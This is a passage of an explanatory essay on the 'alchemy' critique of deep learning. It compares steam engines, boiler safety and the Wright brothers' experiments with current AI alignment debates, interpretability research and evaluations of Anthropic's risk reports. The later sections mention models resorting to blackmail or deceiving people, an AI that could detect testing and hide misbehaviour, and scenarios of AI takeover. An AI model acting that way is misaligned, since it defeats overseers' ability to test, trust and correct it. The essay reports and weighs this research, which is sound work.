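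Rahimi gave alchemists too much credit for some things and too much blame for others. People were smelting copper and making glass thousands of years before Zosimos, so alchemists can at most have improved these crafts. They did contribute acids, pigments, new alloys and equipment for distillation. Zosimos credited an alchemist named Maria with the hot-water bath that cooks still call a bain-marie. Rahimi also said that alchemists believed in leeches, but leeches belong to humoral medicine, in which physicians drew blood to restore the balance of four bodily fluids. Van Helmont opposed bloodletting. He proposed to divide several hundred patients by lot between himself and the physicians who bled people and count the funerals on each side, but nobody seems to have accepted.

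### Gold from lead

Dreyfus was right that the alchemists were working at the wrong level. Chemical reactions rearrange an atom's outer electrons but don't change its nucleus, and an atom is gold only if its nucleus has 79 protons. Lead has 82 protons and mercury has 80. In the best-known early success at making gold, physicists at Harvard bombarded mercury with fast neutrons in 1941 and obtained radioactive gold.

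Physicists have since measured lead turning into gold at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. The collider sends lead nuclei past one another at almost the speed of light. When two of them narrowly miss, the electric field of one acts on the other like a brief pulse of light and can knock protons out of it. A lead nucleus that loses three protons becomes gold. In 2025 the team that runs ALICE, one of the collider's detectors, published measurements of how often this happens. According to CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC*, the collider made about 86 billion gold nuclei between 2015 and 2018. Their total mass was 29 trillionths of a gram, enough for a grain about a thousandth of a millimeter across. Each nucleus hit the equipment and broke apart within a tiny fraction of a second.

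Dreyfus did not mention that physicists, once they understood the atomic nucleus, could explain transmutation and even perform it, but still could not make gold profitably. In deep learning, by contrast, useful results came first, and the explanation of why it works is still incomplete.

### Steam before and after thermodynamics

LeCun's dates for the steam engine are accurate. Thomas Newcomen's first well-documented engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712. James Watt conceived his separate condenser in 1765 and patented it in 1769. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of heat engines in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) clearly stated the first and second laws of thermodynamics in 1850 and 1851. By then, engineers had been building steam engines for well over a century.

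Carnot found that the most work an engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures between which it runs. In modern terms, the largest fraction of the heat that can become work is 1 − T₂/T₁, where T₁ is the temperature of the hot side and T₂ that of the cold side, both measured from absolute zero. With a boiler at 100 °C and a cold side at 20 °C, the limit is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. Heating the boiler to 180 °C raises the limit to about 35%, which is one reason engineers wanted hotter steam at higher pressure. Carnot worked this out while wrongly believing that heat was an indestructible fluid, so a useful theory of the engine came before a correct theory of heat.

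But Newcomen did have some science to draw on. In his engine, steam filled a cylinder below a piston, and a jet of cold water condensed it. This left a partial vacuum, so outside air pressure pushed the piston down. Evangelista Torricelli had argued in the 1640s that air has weight and presses on everything beneath it, and Otto von Guericke demonstrated this pressure in the 1650s. In 1690 Denis Papin described a small cylinder that used condensing steam in the same way. It is unclear how much of this Newcomen, an ironmonger, had read. Still, the science of air pressure existed before the steam engine, though the science of heat came later.

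In the years between Newcomen and Carnot, engineers improved the engine largely by measuring it. Around 1770 John Smeaton built a small experimental engine and changed one thing at a time, recording the effect. His method was close to the ablation studies that Rahimi wanted, and he used it fifty years before Carnot. The full-size engines he then designed did over 50% more work per bushel of coal than typical engines of the day. Watt was repairing a model Newcomen engine at Glasgow University when he found that it wasted most of its steam reheating the cylinder after cold water had cooled it. His friend, the chemist Joseph Black, told him about latent heat, the large amount of heat that steam gives up when it condenses. Watt's separate condenser let the cylinder stay hot.

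### Exploding boilers

*High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, a paper from the early 1990s by the software safety specialist Nancy Leveson, describes what happened when engineers raised the pressure, which LeCun did not mention. IEEE's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted it in 2021. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton kept their engines at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch, and Watt campaigned against higher pressures because he expected explosions. He also had a commercial reason to oppose them, and his rival Richard Trevithick complained that he was exaggerating the accidents. After Watt's patent expired in 1800, Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States built high-pressure engines anyway.

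Watt turned out to be right about the danger. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. It was the boilers that exploded. Engineers had learned a good deal about steam in the cylinder, but they knew little about how pressure builds up in a boiler or how corrosion weakens it. They added safety valves and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. According to Leveson, this was because the engineers who designed these devices did not understand what caused the explosions and assumed that operators would be careful. In practice, the operators had little training and could get more work out of an engine by disabling its safety devices.

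In 1817, a committee of the British Parliament recommended regular boiler inspections, without effect. In the United States, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia spent six years experimenting with boilers, helped by the federal government's first research grant for a technological subject. Its investigators disproved several popular theories of why boilers explode and recommended rules for building them. Congress did not pass a law that reduced steamboat accidents until 1852, after more disasters. Locomotive and factory boilers, which the law did not cover, continued to explode.

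This history supports Rahimi's worry about using poorly understood methods where lives depend on them, but it also shows that understanding was only part of the remedy. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States. The United States had about twice as many people, which explains only a small part of the difference, and engineers in both countries knew the same physics. Britain had been enforcing high standards for boilers, while the United States mostly had not.

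Leveson wrote for software engineers, and her advice resembled what Rahimi and Recht would say about machine learning in 2017. She thought her field put too much effort into inventing tools and too little into finding out whether they worked and why. Like them, she added that she did not want anyone to stop inventing.

### The Wright brothers' missing lift

When Wilbur and Orville Wright began designing gliders, they used an equation that others had already worked out:

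L = k × A × V² × c

L is the lift in pounds, A the area of the wing in square feet and V the speed of the air in miles per hour. The lift coefficient c depends on the shape of the wing and its angle to the wind, and k is the force in pounds on a flat plate of one square foot moving at one mile per hour. Published values of k ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005. The brothers chose 0.005, which the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal had used. This value was named after Smeaton, the same engineer who tested steam engines. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, people had accepted it for almost 150 years.

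The Wright brothers designed their 1901 glider to carry 250 pounds (its own 100 pounds plus a 150-pound pilot) in a 15-mile-per-hour wind at an angle of 5 degrees. NASA recounts that in such a wind the glider could barely lift its own weight, and only at a much steeper angle. From their measurements, the brothers concluded that the Smeaton coefficient, k, was about 0.0033, close to the modern value of 0.00326.

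With the old value, k × V² is 0.005 × 225, or about 1.13 pounds per square foot. With the new value, it is about 0.74, so the predicted lift falls by a third, from 250 pounds to 165. According to another NASA page, the glider produced only about a third of the lift the brothers had predicted, which would be about 83 pounds. Correcting k therefore explains only about half of the shortfall.

The brothers also suspected Lilienthal's lift coefficients, so in the fall of 1901 they built a wind tunnel to measure their own. Their balance compared the lift on a small model wing with the force on a flat plate in the same stream of air. This gave c directly, so an error in k could not affect it. After testing more than fifty models, they found that Lilienthal's figures were correct for the wing he had used but did not apply to wings with very different shapes. They used their own figures to design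 their successful 1902 glider and flew a powered airplane in December 1903.

The Wrights did this without a theory of where lift comes from. Martin Kutta in Germany published an important part of one in 1902. Nikolai Joukowski in Russia gave the general result in 1906, which is that the lift on each foot of a long wing equals the density of the air times its speed times the circulation, a measure of how much faster the air flows over the wing than under it. Ludwig Prandtl explained in 1904 how friction affects the thin layer of air next to a surface. By 1918 he also had a theory of wings of limited length, which explains much of the effect of wing proportions that the Wrights had found in their wind tunnel. LeCun's order is slightly off, since Kutta published before the first powered flight, but the Wrights did not use his work.

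Theory added a fact that the brothers could not have learned from their measurements. The factor k includes the density of the air, so it changes with altitude, as NASA points out. The early Wright airplanes never flew high enough for this to matter, but an engineer who used 0.0033 to design a high-flying airplane would again have got less lift than calculated.

Some of LeCun's other examples are weaker. Radio came before information theory, but James Clerk Maxwell had predicted radio waves from his theory of electromagnetism in the 1860s, about twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced them. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer. Still, LeCun is right that engineers often build things that work long before anyone has a full theory of them, and the steam engine and the airplane would have come later if their inventors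 had waited for one.

But the Wrights did more than tinker, and their wind tunnel tests are a good example of the simple experiments Rahimi wanted. After their glider failed, they tested small wings one by one until they knew which of their numbers were wrong.

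## The alchemy comparison in arguments about AI safety and trust

Chapter 11 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science". It is about alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. They argue that the developers of superhuman AI will not get a second try. Alexey Guzey had already applied the word "alchemy" to alignment research, more hopefully, in his 2023 essay *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry*.

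### The argument of the alchemy chapter

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their goals by hand. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence, an AI better than every human at almost every mental task, would have goals that nobody chose and kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Their chapter on alchemy is about whether anyone knows how to prevent this.

In the book's online supplement, under *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe what a mature science of alignment would look like. Researchers would have competing theories of how an AI's drives change as it gets smarter, would check them against data, and would know which parts of its thinking to monitor. Instead, they see companies that promise to measure their models, hope the problem will turn out to be easy, or plan to have AIs solve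 it. The number of plans doesn't reassure them. They argue that alchemists in 1100 could have offered half a dozen ways of turning lead into gold, all of which would have failed, and that doctors who believed in the four humors could have suggested as many plants for treating rabies.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of measuring without understanding is the Titan, a submersible that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. When critics doubted its carbon-fiber hull, its maker, OceanGate, pointed to sensors that measured strain in the hull. In January 2018 the company's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, warned that monitoring was not enough because the hull could fail within milliseconds. OceanGate fired him. On a dive in July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang and the sensors recorded a permanent change in strain. Nobody at the company recognized this as an emergency,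 and in June 2023 the Titan imploded, killing everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are worse off than OceanGate, since outside experts at least foresaw how the hull might fail and could examine the Titan's wreckage afterwards.

*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* criticizes a plan from Yann LeCun, who rejected the word "alchemy" in 2017 and has since proposed building AI that is submissive to people. It objects that his outline has few specifics and that nobody can reliably train an AI to care about such guardrails.

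Fields usually mature through trial and error. When a boiler exploded, engineers could study the pieces and build a stronger one. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another part of the supplement, explains why Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is different. While an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, developers can test it and survive their mistakes. They have to find alignment methods before an AI can do both, but the methods have to work afterward, and nobody will be left to fix them if they fail.

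Rahimi complained about methods that work but that nobody can explain, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone has a method that works in the case they care about. They don't count a friendly chatbot as a success. The theory of deep learning that some researchers now see taking shape would not satisfy them unless it also predicted what goals a trained system will have. Dreyfus expected AI researchers to fail to produce intelligence, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect researchers to produce it and then fail to control it.

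### Objections to the argument

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers parables instead of evidence. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, so they are also defending their own business. The book's supplement does list some evidence, including models that resorted to blackmail and a version of the chatbot Grok that called itself MechaHitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behavior is recognizably human and therefore poor evidence of alien goals. They also think Yudkowsky and Soares have made their theory impossible to refute by explaining away good behavior as something a model learned to display in training.

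They have a point about the evidence, since anyone who dismisses a model's friendliness as a product of training can't put much weight on hostility from the same model. The cookie example is less convincing, because people trust a coworker partly from knowing a great deal about other people, and the dispute is about whether that knowledge carries over to AI.

Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in the magazine Asterisk, criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's alchemy chapter, which claims that optimistic AI researchers sound like "the alchemists of old". Collier replies that these researchers take the problem as seriously as Yudkowsky and Soares do, but disagree with them about the facts. Most of them expect AI to improve continuously, so that future systems will resemble present ones closely enough for current research to be useful. In a footnote, Collier adds that the book is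 wrong about alchemists, whose texts were "painfully specific and process oriented."

That is true of George Starkey's notebooks, though less so of his published books. But a more accurate picture of alchemists helps Yudkowsky and Soares's argument more than it hurts it. Starkey tested his conjectures and weighed his materials, and he still could not make gold, because he was wrong about what metals are. An assayer could at least tell him that he had failed by testing a small sample of metal, whereas alignment researchers have no equivalent test.

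Rabies is a weaker example for Yudkowsky and Soares's case. Louis Pasteur had a working vaccine in 1885, before anyone had seen the virus or knew what a virus was, so someone can succeed in a field that is only partly mature. But Pasteur could try his vaccine on dogs first, and they deny that alignment researchers have anything equivalent.

Many critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* think researchers can learn from mistakes with weaker AI systems. Barnett and colleagues point out that people made cars and airplanes safer by building successive versions and correcting their faults. They think the same has happened with language models, since OpenAI never discovered a solution to alignment but made its models much easier to control by releasing them, noticing problems and fixing them. They also see a long continuum between a powerless AI and one that can take over the world. They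 place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, because nobody can simply switch it off, but it could not easily wipe out humanity. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, shares many of the book's fears but adds that researchers have already learned a lot from models that tried to deceive people.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a weak AI is in a different situation from one that could take over. They compare testing it to making a coworker, Bob, mock dictator of a town where people can still beat him up, which is a poor way to learn whether he would be a safe dictator. Developers could try to fool an AI into believing that it has a chance to take over, but an AI that falls for fake weapons is different from the later AI that will have real ones. They also point to Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions for centuries but fails at speeds close to that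 of light. The only early warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

The Newtonian example also partly supports their critics. Newton's laws are accurate enough for most spaceflight, and astronomers had noticed the problem with Mercury's orbit by 1859, long before anyone needed relativity to build anything. Whether a tested theory fails in new conditions depends on how different those conditions are.

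In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, accepts that slow progress would help and that studying current models is worthwhile, but argues that neither gives anyone a second attempt at aligning the first AI able to take over. He compares this to astronomers discovering an asteroid too late for more than one attempt to deflect it. Experience with earlier spacecraft would be useful, but there would still be only one attempt.

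He is right about that, but gradual progress would make the one attempt less of a leap. An AI that tried to seize power and failed could do serious damage and still leave people able to learn from the attempt. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, asks why the book expects such a clean break between AIs that are safe to study and the first one that is too dangerous. The book does not answer this convincingly, and the case for near-certain extinction depends on the answer. There is still a case for caution, because nobody has shown that the change will be gradual either.

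Kraus also finds the book's main story unrealistic. Its fictional AI, Sable, can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the time its training ends, but its makers do no real safety testing. MoveTheNeedle.news reported that Claude helped Levent Alpöge prove the hypothesis in November 2026. Claude's maker, Anthropic, does test its models and has let outsiders review its assessment of their risks.

### How much researchers understand

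Yudkowsky and Soares claim that people "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions to the alignment problem are right. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He thinks much alignment research looks like normal science, which people are fairly good at evaluating, although he expects the conceptual parts to be harder to evaluate.

*Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (May 2026), is a good example of what normal science can do here. They compared ways of training older Claude models to behave well. Training on cases similar to those in a test improved a model's score on that test, but this did not carry over to separate audits. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas worked better. It cut the model's own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although advising someone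 about a dilemma is very different from facing one. Stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how Claude should act and why.

This is close to the kind of experiment Rahimi wanted. It shows developers that a model can do well on a test by learning the test, and that teaching the reasons for good behavior may carry over better to new situations. But it does not explain why, and none of these situations gave the model a real chance to take over. Good behavior also does not usually carry over so well. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in a discussion of the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

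Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained network produces its outputs, and it might let developers check what a model has learned without relying only on its behavior. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for it in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He admitted that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work and called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology." Steam engines are only a partial precedent, because Newcomen had no theory of heat but knew what each part of his engine was for.

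Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million "features", or patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, in a medium-sized Claude model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. He wanted something like a brain scan that could show whether a model tends to lie or seek power. His goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems by 2027, but he worried that extremely capable AI might arrive first.

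*AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), applies a much stricter standard to much smaller networks. These networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while large language models have billions. ARC, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, has spent most of its time on networks that take a short list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

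For ARC, explaining a network means calculating how accurate it is from its structure, without running it on examples. The calculation should be at least as accurate as testing the network on random lists with the same amount of computation. ARC also counts the surprising facts the explanation relies on, measured in bits. For instance, a parameter could be positive or negative, so checking its sign adds one bit. ARC calls a network fully understood only if the total surprise is no greater than the amount of optimization used to select the network.

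A network with 10 parameters that handles lists of two numbers makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. ARC calculated nearly the same error rate from the parameters in a handful of operations, whereas testing would have taken tens of thousands of lists. Its explanation took about 40 bits, of which 14 were for the signs and sizes of parameters, 4 for comparing pairs of numbers derived from them, and 22 for finding that two other pairs were equal to within about one part in 2,000. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimization in training, so it is fairly comfortable saying it fully understands the network.

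ARC thinks it "more-or-less" understands a network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432. The larger network has 16 neurons and gives the right answer for 95.3% of lists of ten numbers. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One of them keeps track of the largest number before the most recent one. The researchers used this idea to build, by hand, a somewhat larger network that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC still can't calculate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as testing can measure it. ARC would consider doing so a major research breakthrough.

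Amodei's goal does not require this much understanding. A doctor can find a tumor on a brain scan without knowing how the brain works. But the 10-parameter network illustrates how fuller understanding could let researchers estimate failures so rare that testing might miss them.

### Trust without understanding

People already trust many medicines that nobody can fully explain. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane did not show how it reduces pain and inflammation until 1971. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades and still do not know exactly how it works. Rahimi thought alchemy was fine for photo sharing but not for health care, which itself often relies on trials without an explanation of how a treatment works.

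Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of rigor in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Conceptual rigor means being clear about basic terms, such as "intelligence". Epistemic rigor, which Rahimi wanted more of, means establishing scientific understanding through reproducible results, successful predictions and explanations of why methods work. Operational rigor means making sure systems perform reliably in practice, through testing, monitoring and sound design. In AI, Nguyen writes, operational rigor "is not derived from prior understanding; it substitutes for it." Aeronautical engineers, by contrast, test airplanes whose behavior they can largely predict from theory.

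He notes that medicine also works with incomplete explanations, yet people don't call it alchemy. He thinks this is because scientists in mature fields usually know at what level to look for an answer, such as the molecule or the cell. With a neural network, it is often unclear whether a behavior comes from particular neurons, the training data or the training procedure.

That may explain the label, but trust in medicines depends more on how trials work. Suppose 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect. If the risk to each patient is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% if p is more than about 1 in 1,000. Doctors can therefore be fairly confident that the risk is below about 1 in 1,000 without knowing how the drug works. But this assumes future patients will be like the ones in the trial. In the late 1950s companies sold thalidomide as a safe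 sedative without properly testing its effects in pregnancy, and thousands of women who took it had babies with severe malformations.

The same reasoning applies to AI. If a model gets through a million test conversations without a particular kind of failure, the failure rate is probably below about 3 in a million. That estimate holds only if later conversations resemble the tests, and they may not. Nguyen gives the example of image classifiers that were much better at recognizing cows on grass than cows on a beach. Unlike a drug, an AI may also be able to tell that it is being tested. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that it may then hide the behavior its testers are looking for.

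Nguyen thinks developers might achieve more general intelligence through operational rigor, by optimizing whatever they can measure. For alignment, he thinks they will need the other two kinds of rigor as well, because they have to decide what a powerful system must never do and then understand whether it has the intended goals even in conditions its training did not cover.

In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples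 that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's judgment shows that people can have some grounds for trusting a system they do not understand if they have good evidence that it is too weak to do the harm they fear. But those grounds do not apply to a more capable model. A drug that passed its trials in 2026 will be the same drug in 2027, but AI developers will have replaced their models with stronger ones by then.
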